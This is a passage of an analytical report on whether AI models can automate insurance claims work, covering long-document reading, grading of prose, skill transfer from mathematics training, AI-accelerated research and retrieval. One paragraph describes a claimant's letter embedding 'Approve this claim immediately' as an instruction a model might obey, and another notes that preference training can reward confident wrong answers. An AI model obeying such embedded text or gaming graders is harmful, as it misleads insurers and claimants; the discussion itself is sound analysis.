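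A model's score should fall as the evidence for an answer is spread over more passages, because each passage is another chance for error. If a model correctly uses any given passage 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it correctly answers about 74% of the questions that depend on ten passages. In practice, a reader may also need one passage to see why another matters. For example, an amendment on page 80 can look irrelevant to someone who has forgotten an exclusion on page 12.

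Length causes a separate problem. A document that doesn't fit into the context window has to go in piece by piece, and a person or program has to choose the pieces. Larger windows have mostly removed this obstacle for a single policy document, but a model can still fail to use all of the text in its window well. Tests that hide one odd sentence in a long text and ask the model to retrieve it are a poor guide to office work, because the question already describes what the model has to find.

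GPT-5 passed the document test in 2025, so strong models have been at the level of the hurried expert for over a year. Surge AI's test on professional documents is harder. The best model still fails about two-thirds of its tasks, though missing one point is enough to fail a task. The documents average 46 pages, no longer than many claim files.

### Following written instructions

An insurer's guidelines for a refusal letter might require the examiner to quote the exclusion in full, give the deadline for an appeal, avoid admitting liability, and keep to one page. A program can check some of these rules, such as the page limit. Others need judgement, because a sympathetic sentence about the claimant's loss can sound like an admission. The rules can also conflict, for example when the exclusion fills most of the page.

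Models also have difficulty telling instructions apart from the material they apply to. If a claimant's letter contains the sentence "Approve this claim immediately", a human examiner knows that this is a customer's wish and not an order from the boss. A model receives both the guidelines and the letter as text and has to work out which to obey. A model with excellent reading comprehension may still get this wrong, and a dishonest claimant has a reason to exploit the confusion.

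A model also has to remember some instructions for days. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' sample tasks, it must format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. They classify this as long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. An office can avoid much of this problem by including its guidelines with every request. That works for written rules, but less well for a correction a supervisor made in passing.

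### Comparing AI's writing with people's

The OECD's *Evolving AI capabilities and the school curriculum* (2025) uses writing as its case study because AI's abilities there are already highly visible. Models clearly write fluently, but it is harder to establish whether they write as well as a professional.

The obvious way to test a model's writing is to show readers a letter by the model and one by a person, hide who wrote which, and ask which is better. The author is hidden because readers may rate a text lower if they believe a machine wrote it, or higher because they are impressed. This doesn't always work, because readers who know the phrases a model tends to use can often guess which letter it wrote.

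A blind comparison measures different things depending on who the judges are. A reader's own response is much of what counts in judging a short story, although a novelist and a casual reader may respond differently. If the task is a letter refusing an insurance claim, a reader who sees only the two letters can judge tone and clarity but can't tell that the more polished one cites the wrong clause. Judges need the whole file and enough knowledge of insurance to use it. General readers' preference for AI's prose is therefore decent evidence about style but almost no evidence about whether the letter does its job.

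Win rates also don't show how bad a model's worst letters are. Suppose experienced examiners prefer the model's letter in 70 out of 100 pairs. In the other 30, the model's letter might be slightly duller, or it might tell a family that they have 60 days to appeal when they have 30. An insurer could use the model if its letters were sometimes duller, but would need a person to check every letter if some gave the wrong deadline. A more informative test for full automation would be to ask examiners how many of the model's letters they would refuse to send, and how many of their colleagues' letters.

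### Why prose is hard to grade

A refusal letter can be written well in many different ways, so a program has no single correct version to compare it with. Simple substitutes, such as counting the words the letter shares with a sample letter, penalise good letters that are phrased differently.

Graders usually use one of two methods. The first is a checklist, which breaks "is this a good letter?" into smaller questions such as "does it give the appeal deadline?" These are easier to answer reliably, but a letter can satisfy every item and still confuse the claimant. The second is to collect people's choices between pairs of texts and fit a score to each text. The logistic curve described earlier converts the difference between two scores into the chance that a reader prefers the first text, so readers should prefer a text that scores one point higher than another 73% of the time. Developers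 can train one model to predict these scores for new texts, and then train another to write texts that score well.

Training on graders' preferences is a large part of why models write so readably, but it teaches a model to produce whatever the graders prefer. If they can't check the facts, they may rate a confident wrong sentence above a hedged correct one. If they like long answers, the answers get longer. A mathematical answer that passes the checker is usually right, whereas the writing that graders prefer may not be the best writing, and more training can widen that gap. Developers therefore have a reason to expect faster progress on tasks that a program can check.

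Using AI models as graders makes the process much cheaper, but it raises the question of how far they agree with experts. The usual figure, the percentage of texts on which the two agree, can be very misleading. Suppose an expert and an AI grader each approve 90% of letters and agree on 88% of them. Two graders who approved 90% of letters at random would already agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, is

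κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here it is only 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In this example the AI grader catches just four of every ten letters that the expert would reject, and catching those letters was the reason for having a grader.

Experts disagree with one another, so no grader can agree with all of them. A fair standard is whether the AI agrees with an expert about as often as a second expert does. An AI grader that meets this standard may still miss the same things as the AI that wrote the text. If both miss the significance of an amendment on page 80, the grader will approve a letter that ignores it.

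### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence concerns English. Hendrycks and colleagues' usage test covers only English spelling, punctuation and grammar. *PISA-Bench* (2025) notes that most tests combining text and images are also predominantly in English, and therefore builds a multilingual test from 122 PISA questions.

The OECD's experts listed the ability to work in many languages as a strength of GPT-4o, which seems right for widely used languages such as Spanish. But models learn language from text, and some languages have far less of it than others. A model probably writes worse in a language with a few thousand web pages than it does in Spanish.

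Translating the same questions into several languages is a good way to isolate language ability, because the content stays the same. But translated questions don't test the local knowledge that office work requires. A claims examiner in Mexico City has to know Mexican insurance law and the phrases Mexican insurers use, and a translated American question tests neither. A model could do equally well in English and Spanish and still write a letter that a Mexican lawyer would find strange.

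### Models against a skilled worker

In typed English, the best models match or exceed a skilled office worker at decoding, understanding a passage, spelling and grammar, and they work far faster. They probably also reach that level in fluent general writing, since GPT-4 already met the standard for a graduate-school applicant in 2023.

It is still unsettled how well AI models can combine evidence across a long file, write a letter that is accurate as well as readable, work in languages with little written text, or follow a large set of guidelines, especially when some of the guidelines exist only as last week's corrections. In most of these cases, the quality of the sentences is no longer the problem. For example, a model that misses an amendment on page 80 could explain it well if someone pointed to it.

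## Whether skill at coding and mathematics carries over to other work

If progress in coding and mathematics is going to solve the problem of combining evidence across a long file, an insurer might not need to care how well today's models do it. There are two arguments that such progress will solve it.

According to the one-ability argument, coding, mathematics and claims handling all draw on the same underlying ability. Programs can easily check code and calculations, so developers can build up the ability on those tasks, and AI gets better at handling claims too. In the automated-research argument, AI has to become good enough at coding and mathematics to do AI research, and then work out how to build whatever is missing, so skill at coding doesn't have to carry over to insurance.

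If either argument is right, developers don't have to aim at knowledge and language separately.

### The general factor in AI test scores

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures how strong this pattern is with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of test scores that differs most from one model to the next. If any two of *K* tests correlate at *r*, that sum accounts for this share of all the variation in scores:

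(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With 20 tests, the first component accounts for 100% of the variation when the correlation between tests, *r*, is 1, and 5% when *r* is 0. Epoch's first component accounts for about half, roughly what 20 tests would give if they typically correlated at 0.5. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores high on it is better at more or less everything Epoch included.

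However, Epoch included few tests that resemble the work of a claims office. The twelve tests with the largest weights are mostly mathematics, coding, science questions and puzzles. The component therefore shows that skills in these areas are correlated, which is a much narrower finding than a correlation among all skills.

Epoch also finds a weaker second component, of borderline statistical significance. It gives positive weights to agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks on a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics. So among models with the same general score, those that were better at agentic tasks tended to be worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The trade-off between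 agentic tasks and advanced mathematics is a problem for the one-ability argument, because agentic tests are closer to office work than FrontierMath is.

A separate Epoch AI analysis of 17 tests looks more favourable. The median rank correlation is 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

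But Epoch warns that some pairs of tests have only about five models in common, and that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. One test covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Newer models beat much older ones at almost anything, so scores on two tests can correlate even if skill at one doesn't carry over to the other.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by grouping models of about the same age. On four tests covering general knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component accounts for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounts for 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The usual figure for tests of people is 40% to 60%. Krakauer suggests that models have begun to specialise, but acknowledges that four models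 are too few to confirm it.

Krakauer also reports a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. This probably doesn't refute the one-ability argument, because the models tested on MMLU-Pro, the newer test, were mostly ones that already did very well on HumanEval. Their coding scores differed too little to show much correlation with anything, much as reading ability seems unimportant among claims examiners who can all read.

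### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve models only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, but the scores still rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once.

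If skill at coding and mathematics carries over to other work, a model that gets better at proofs will also get better at spotting an amendment on page 80 of an insurance document, at no extra cost to the insurer. Otherwise, it won't improve at that task until someone collects claim files, writes training tasks and pays for the computing.

Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became excellent at it without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which seems wasteful if training on mathematics would be enough. Neither point is decisive, since training on industry tasks might improve performance on everything. Epoch suggests checking whether scores on a very unusual test follow the general component, but outsiders can't tell which tests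 are unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data.

The contingent explanation doesn't necessarily count against automation. Epoch doubts there is any limit in principle to how many things developers can train for, though they would have to keep paying for each one.

A general factor can also leave out abilities that matter for work. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, points out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model of a generation has, or that every model lacks. If no model can remember a correction a supervisor made last week, for example, memory has no effect on the general factor, and even the model with the highest score will repeat the mistake in its next letter.

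The team thinks this partly explains why different researchers have found one, two or three factors in AI test scores, depending on which models and tests they used. The team has a stake here, because it promotes a rival method that defines 18 capabilities in advance. But its objection seems right, because a general score can show which model is best but not whether that model is good enough for the job.

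### People and models on the same scales

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to compare AI systems with people directly by putting both into the same statistical model. It included nine groups of people, among them average adults, experts and committees of experts. A single scale doesn't work for this comparison because most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and about as well as random guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI systems do the reverse.

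The Lab therefore gave each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each test has four weights, *a*₁ to *a*₄, that set how much each ability counts, along with a difficulty *b* and a score *g* that guessing would earn. The expected score is then

*g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + exp(−(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *b*)))

On a test with four options per question, *g* is 0.25, so someone whose weighted abilities exactly match the difficulty should get 62.5%. The Lab named each ability after the tests that depended on it most:

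| Ability | Tests that define it | The best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, chemistry and biology questions, FrontierMath | Above every group of people |
| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, long software tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles, visual physics problems | Probably above average adults, below experts |
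| Older question answering | Tests that models had nearly solved by 2024 | Unknown, since the newest models haven't taken them |

Models are furthest ahead of people where recall matters most, which is good evidence for the view that AI passed the knowledge threshold some time ago. On one set of chemistry questions, experts score 43% and the best model scores 81%. But every model since 2023 scores above every group of people on this scale, including models that nobody would have trusted to do chemistry lab work. As the Lab acknowledges, the scale seems to measure breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

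Long software tasks fall on the same scale as freelance projects, while FrontierMath falls on a different scale, along with chemistry questions. This fits Epoch's second component and suggests that coding skill may predict how well a model handles other long computer tasks better than mathematical skill does.

These results are fragile. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and test have a score, and the Lab has to estimate each test-taker's four abilities from an average of about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The Lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the groups of people differently. In those runs, the best models are still below average adults in fluid intelligence,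 but close to passing every group of people in agentic work.

The formula is a bigger problem for anyone looking for prerequisites. It adds the weighted abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Because it assumes that no ability has a threshold, it can't be used to test whether knowledge has one. The Lab also tried a version closer to the weakest-link rule, but the calculation never converged. A compromise between the two converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. These results are weak evidence that abilities compensate for one another in real tasks, because the data may be too sparse to support a more demanding formula.

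### Training a model on one subject

Correlations can't distinguish the deep explanation from the contingent one, but an experiment might. If one ability drives performance in every field, a model trained only on mathematics should also get better at law and medicine.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before the last stage of training. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 percentage points on mathematics tests and 5.82 on coding tests, but lost 0.27 on tests of medical, legal and financial reasoning and fact-checking.

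Those models differed in many other ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. The mathematics and coding copies improved in their own areas but got worse on the knowledge-heavy tests.

This result is weaker evidence against the one-ability argument than it looks, because the copy that trained on knowledge-heavy questions got better at mathematics and worse at knowledge-heavy tests. Reinforcement learning didn't improve this small model's performance on knowledge-heavy tests, whatever it practised on. That fits with how little information a pass-or-fail reward carries, and with the researchers' decision to remove questions of pure factual recall from the training set.

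Hu and colleagues say the pattern held when they changed the starting model. They repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics was again about five points. But the original model had lost 1.81 points outside mathematics, whereas the Llama model gained 1.41, so the answer to whether skills carry over at all differed between the two models.

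In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained larger Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, in six areas with 3,000 examples each. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when they trained on something else. Unless they trained on the specific task, they hardly improved at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, or answering questions about tables, which is the closest of the six to office work.

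The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pre-training, but few logic puzzles or tables. On this account, training in one subject helps a model in another only by drawing out what it already knows. If this is right, the one-ability argument depends on prior knowledge, because reasoning practice carries over only to subjects the model has already read about. The explanation is still a guess, because the researchers didn't test it by varying what the models had read.

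When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model only on difficult mathematics problems, it scored higher on a mathematics competition than when trained on all the problems (21.7% versus 15.8%), but lower on an easy coding test (73.1% versus 82.3%). Training on all six areas together worked about as well as, or better than, training on each separately. That is encouraging for a developer who wants to improve everything at once, as in the contingent world.

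Whether skill carries over also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the same 7-billion-weight model on an arithmetic game. Both got better at logic puzzles, but the average coding score of the version fresh from pre-training fell from 67% to 30%, while that of the version that had already learned to follow instructions fell only from 73% to 71%.

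### One experiment, run twice

The most optimistic result comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone, in two different ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here from a larger model. These are the average scores:

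| Tests | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Conversation, common sense, following instructions | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but its four individual scores average 51.0.)

Both methods nearly doubled the mathematics score, but imitation made the model worse at much else, while reinforcement learning improved the other two groups as well. This is probably because a model trained on its own attempts only has to favour some things it already does over others, whereas copying another model's solutions can change how it writes in general.

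A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried to explain why such studies disagree. They trained the same Qwen model on mathematics problems from the same source, and did the same with Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google with 12 billion weights. Eleven tests appear in both studies' results, and the seven below cover most of what matters here. Each cell gives the score before and after reinforcement learning:

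| Test | Huan and colleagues, Qwen | Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Qwen | Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Healthcare exam (HEAD-QA) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
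| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting made-up content (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

The two Qwen columns should be nearly identical, but they go in opposite directions in the last two rows. Gemma got slightly worse at five of the table's six non-mathematics tests. Given these results, it would be unwise to predict how mathematics training will affect another skill, even in a model that someone has already tested.

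The planning row is the strangest, because the same untrained model scored 10.7 in one study and 54.3 in the other. That gap, which comes from how the researchers ran the test, is nearly four times the gain from training in the second study. The planning test also accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in "other reasoning" that Huan and colleagues found.

The most likely cause is the format of the answers. Programs mark these tests, and they may give no credit to a correct answer in an unexpected form. After imitation training, both models in the newer study scored exactly zero on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test on which random guessing would get about half. Ignorance alone can't explain a score that far below chance. Hu and colleagues report that a model got 3% on a set of medical questions whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Li and colleagues traced some of their losses to answers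 the marking program couldn't extract. Some of the transfer and some of the forgetting reported in these studies is probably a model learning or unlearning how to present an answer. Offices need answers in the right format, but learning to provide them doesn't add to a model's knowledge of a subject such as medicine.

The healthcare exam is the cleanest test of knowledge in the table. Its score hardly changed (+2.6, +0.9 and −0.5 points), while mathematics rose by as much as 43 points. Getting better at mathematics was not enough to raise the exam score much, perhaps because the exam draws on a different ability, or perhaps because it draws on the same ability but also requires facts that mathematics would not teach.

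### Why the same training helps one task and hurts another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the mixed results by splitting an answer into two steps, in which the model picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning on mathematics makes the strategies that work in mathematics more likely, and this preference spreads to other questions that the model treats as similar. The model's answers to those questions improve if the same strategies work there and get worse if they don't.

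Suppose a model handles a certain type of claim by reasoning from general principles 30% of the time, calculating something 20% of the time, and searching the policy for an exception the other 50%. Mathematics training favours the first two strategies. In the extreme case of the theory, the model drops the third and keeps the other two in their old proportions, so they rise to 60% and 40%. It is then twice as likely to use the right strategy when general principles settle the claim, but it never uses the right one when the claim depends on an exception.

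To check this, the researchers collected 16 answers from the Qwen model to each of 240 questions, before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the 16 earlier answers to the same question, but it might have appeared if the researchers had collected more answers before training.

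The theory also predicts that training can make a model more reliable without letting it solve more problems. On the 2024 mathematics competition, the trained Qwen model solved 33% of problems on a single try, up from 16%. Given 1,024 tries at each problem, it solved 83% at least once, down from 90%, a drop of only two problems out of 30. On a planning puzzle that the original model almost never solved, the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. The pattern therefore depends on the task. For full automation, improvement on a single try matters more, because an office cannot send a claimant many letters in the hope that one is right.

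All of these experiments used models far smaller than the strongest ones of 2026. The largest had 32 billion weights, and most had 14 billion or fewer. Within that range, size doesn't seem to help skills carry over. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found much the same pattern at 32 billion weights as at 7 billion, and Hu and colleagues found that the gap between the subject a model was trained on and other subjects was wider in larger models. The experiments are good evidence that mathematics training doesn't automatically improve everything, but they are weak evidence about how much carries over in frontier models, which are far larger and are trained on many subjects at once. Only the companies that train those models can measure that.

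### If AI does the research

The automated-research argument can hold even if learning mathematics teaches a model nothing about insurance, because it depends on AI inventing better ways to teach models about insurance.

AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

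METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If that is right and the pace is 1.9 times what it was, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

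The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many test scores into a single number. The index is therefore another measure of the general factor, and it fails to measure the same abilities. It can show that models are improving faster at tasks that tests cover and programs can mark. If no test requires a model to remember a correction from the previous week, the index could double without any improvement in that ability.

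Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the argument furthest. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, although the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" it in a securities filing earlier that week. Cotra adds that if each improvement in AI also speeds up the next one, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A superintelligent system could presumably learn other kinds of work, such as insurance.

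Whether the speed-up compounds depends on the parts of research that aren't coding. Suppose researchers spend a share *c* of their time on coding, AI makes coding *k* times faster, and the rest of the work takes as long as before. They then get through

1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*k*)

times as much. If *c* is a half, coding ten times faster gives a factor of 1.8, and infinitely fast coding gives only 2. METR's Thomas Kwa makes a similar point about Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling. The cap disappears if AI also takes over choosing experiments and interpreting results. But those are harder to check than code is, so the argument can't simply assume that skill at coding will bring them along.

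Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. This is to be expected because prose is hard to grade automatically, so an AI researcher can run ten thousand experiments overnight on a coding test but not on writing refusal letters.

The gap can grow even while AI gets better at open-ended work. This happens if, for example, progress on verifiable tasks doubles in speed while progress on open-ended ones continues at its old pace. An insurer only needs the model's letters to be good enough, even if its proofs are better. The gap is a reason to expect the claims office to lag behind the software company, but we can't infer much from it about how long the lag will be.

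### Coding as a way to get knowledge

Even if automated research succeeds completely, it doesn't remove the need for knowledge. To automate claims handling, an automated researcher might turn old claim files into training tasks, build a memory that keeps a supervisor's corrections, and train a grader for letters. All three are coding projects that also need information from outside the code. An insurer provides the files, the supervisor makes the corrections, and courts, regulators and customers set the standard for a fair letter.

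The argument is a prediction that AI will acquire the missing knowledge quickly and cheaply. That may well be true. If Epoch's contingent explanation is right, the main obstacle is the cost of training models for each kind of work separately, and automated researchers could greatly reduce that cost. They might also find ways to train models on fewer examples, such as a few hundred claim files instead of the many thousands needed now.

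Faster research speeds up only the parts of learning that don't require waiting for real-world results. An insurer can hand over ten years of closed files in an afternoon. But if it changes its policy wording in January, it may not know until the summer which refusals claimants will appeal, and not until the following year which ones the courts will overturn.

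## Whether look-up and reasoning can replace stored knowledge

When an insurer changes its policy wording, it can put the new wording in a database, and the AI model that handles its claims can read it when a claim arrives. The insurer doesn't have to retrain the model. If that works for one policy, it might work for nearly everything a claims examiner knows, and then AI wouldn't have to store much knowledge.

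This is the most serious objection to the idea that stored knowledge is a prerequisite. It relies on five premises:

1. Somebody has written down the facts the job needs, and the system can get at the text.
2. The system notices when it lacks a fact, and can find it.
3. It understands what it finds.
4. It can reason well without a large store of facts.
5. Looking things up is cheap enough to compete with a human worker.

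If all five premises hold, a system needs only reasoning, tools and enough language to use them. The premise about written facts fails for know-how that no document contains, but it holds for policies, price lists and court decisions, which cover a lot of office work. Experiments provide evidence on most of the other premises.

### The cognitive core

The best-known version of the idea comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy says pre-training does two unrelated things, filling a model with facts and building the machinery for solving problems. He wants to keep the machinery, which he calls the "cognitive core", and remove most of the facts. He suspects the facts do harm, because models rely on them in situations unlike anything on the internet. People memorise badly,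 which he thinks forces them to find general patterns.

Karpathy guesses that in twenty years a core with a billion weights, about a thousandth of the size of the largest models, could hold a productive conversation. If asked for a fact it lacked, it would recognise the gap and look it up. Windows Central quotes OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, describing a similar ideal of "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with room for a trillion tokens of text and access to every possible tool.

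Looking information up has an advantage over recalling it from training. Karpathy calls the knowledge in a model's weights a "hazy recollection" of its training text, whereas text in its context window is directly available. According to Patel, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model stores about 0.07 bits for each token of its training text but uses 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, about 35 million times as much. The ratio exaggerates the advantage, since a token can be written in fewer than 20 bits, but a model certainly quotes a policy more accurately when the text is in its context window.

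A related argument is that fluid reasoning determines when human work ends. When machines took over most farm work, people could move into new jobs because they learned new tasks faster than machines did. Once AI learns any new task at least as quickly and as well as a person, at no higher cost, it can take over each new task as soon as it appears. People then have no new jobs to move into, regardless of what AI knew at the start.

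This argument seems right, but it is about learning. A fast learner, like the brilliant newcomer to insurance, still ends up with the knowledge. Karpathy's proposal goes further, because his core would keep looking up most facts.

### What a look-up takes

Suppose a claimant writes that a bathroom wall "has been wet for a while". The policy covers sudden leaks but excludes "repeated seepage". To settle the claim, a model that knows little has to go through five steps, and most of them draw on something it must already have:

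| Step | In this claim | What the model needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Form a query | Search for "repeated seepage" | The idea that duration matters, and the insurers' word for it |
| Fetch | Get the clause and the plumber's report | Very little, if the search tool is good |
| Read | Work out what the clause excludes | Language, and some idea of how pipes leak |
| Judge | Notice that the clause is from last year's edition | Knowing that editions differ and which one applies |
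| Combine | Decide whether this leak counts as seepage | Reasoning, with all the passages in view |

A search tool that matches meanings as well as words might find the clause from the query "wet wall", so writing the query may not take much expertise. But no search tool can help if the model doesn't recognize that there is something to look up.

Search clearly improves answers. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on checking claims from memory and then with web search. On the questions they answered, search raised accuracy by 27.0 to 42.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The models had scored about the same from memory, so the different gains suggest that using search is a separate skill from recall. The small Qwen3-8B gained the least and the much larger gpt-oss-120b the most. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but this is some evidence against the idea that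 a small model with a search engine could match a large one.

Some of the errors came from models answering from the snippets on the search results page without opening any of the pages. When the openly available models did this on sports questions, 20.2% of their answers were out of date, compared with 2.1% when they cited a page they had opened. The 2.1% is one answer out of 48, so the true rate could be several times higher, but probably not as high as 20%.

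The quality of the search tool matters just as much. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool. With two other tools it scored 41.0% and 36.1%, worse than with no search at all, presumably because it sometimes replaced a correct answer from memory with a wrong one it found. Scores also depended on the model, since Qwen3.8-27B reached only 42.4% with OpenAI's tool. A controlled version of the test mixed the right document with irrelevant ones, and about four in ten answers were still wrong. Accuracy stayed between 58% and 63% whether there were five irrelevant documents or twenty, so the irrelevant documents apparently weren't the main problem.

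Tests of search can also overstate how much a model depends on searching. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that designers can hardly guarantee that a question requires search, because different models were trained on different text. Designers therefore choose obscure subjects and questions that chain several facts together, but this works only partly. When *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed all tools, models still solved, on average, 38.9% of the questions in such tests at least once in four tries. Models may therefore sometimes use search to confirm answers they could already give without it.

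Another result in the same study is more favorable to the look-up view, because it shows that a model with weak recall can evidently still search well. On one of the tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 20.4% of the questions from memory, but search raised its score by 49.4 points. MiniMax M2.5, which answered the most questions from memory, gained 28.5 points, partly because it had less room to improve.

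### What readers bring to a text

The reading step looks as if it needs only language, but studies of people suggest otherwise. In the best-known one, Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, gave 64 American seventh- and eighth-graders a 625-word account of half an inning of baseball. The pupils re-enacted the game with wooden players and retold it in words. Recht and Leslie divided the text into 197 ideas and counted how many each pupil recalled:

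| | Knew a lot about baseball | Knew little |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers | 131.5 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers | 113.8 | 48.4 |

Poor readers who knew baseball recalled far more than good readers who didn't. Recht and Leslie conclude that knowledge can make up for poor reading, which is a little too strong because reading ability probably mattered too. Good readers recalled 18 to 20 more ideas than poor readers with similar knowledge, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Recht and Leslie report no significant effect of reading ability because they tested eight measures together. The text was also easy, and the pupils could ask about unfamiliar words, so poor reading would presumably matter more with a ninety-page policy.

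There may also be a minimum amount of knowledge that readers need. *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?* reports on 3,534 high-school students who took a test of background knowledge about ecology and then a reading test on the same subject. Below a certain level of knowledge, students who knew more understood the reading only slightly better (a slope of 0.18). Above that level, the slope was 0.81. Some words, such as "ecosystem" and "habitat", were more important to know than others. The study is correlational, so able students may have both known more and read better, but the result fits the idea that readers need the basic concepts of a subject before more facts help much.

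These findings don't show that the knowledge has to be old, and fresh knowledge seems to work at least as well. Learning and the Brain's *The Complex Relationship between Knowledge and Reading* describes a 2026 study in which Australian eight-year-olds learned about a topic in class and then read a related passage. Those who read it soon afterwards did better than those who waited four weeks, although the delay made no significant difference to strong readers. A model could get the same benefit by spending a few seconds reading an introduction to plumbing before it opens the claim file, but it would still have to identify plumbing as the subject to read about.

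### Small models that reason well

The cognitive core also requires reasoning to come apart from knowledge. The clearest evidence that it can, at least partly, comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*. They trained a model with only 3 billion weights to compete with much larger ones on problems whose answers a program can check:

| Model | Weights | Mathematics competition (AIME 2026) | Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
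|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3% | 70.2% |
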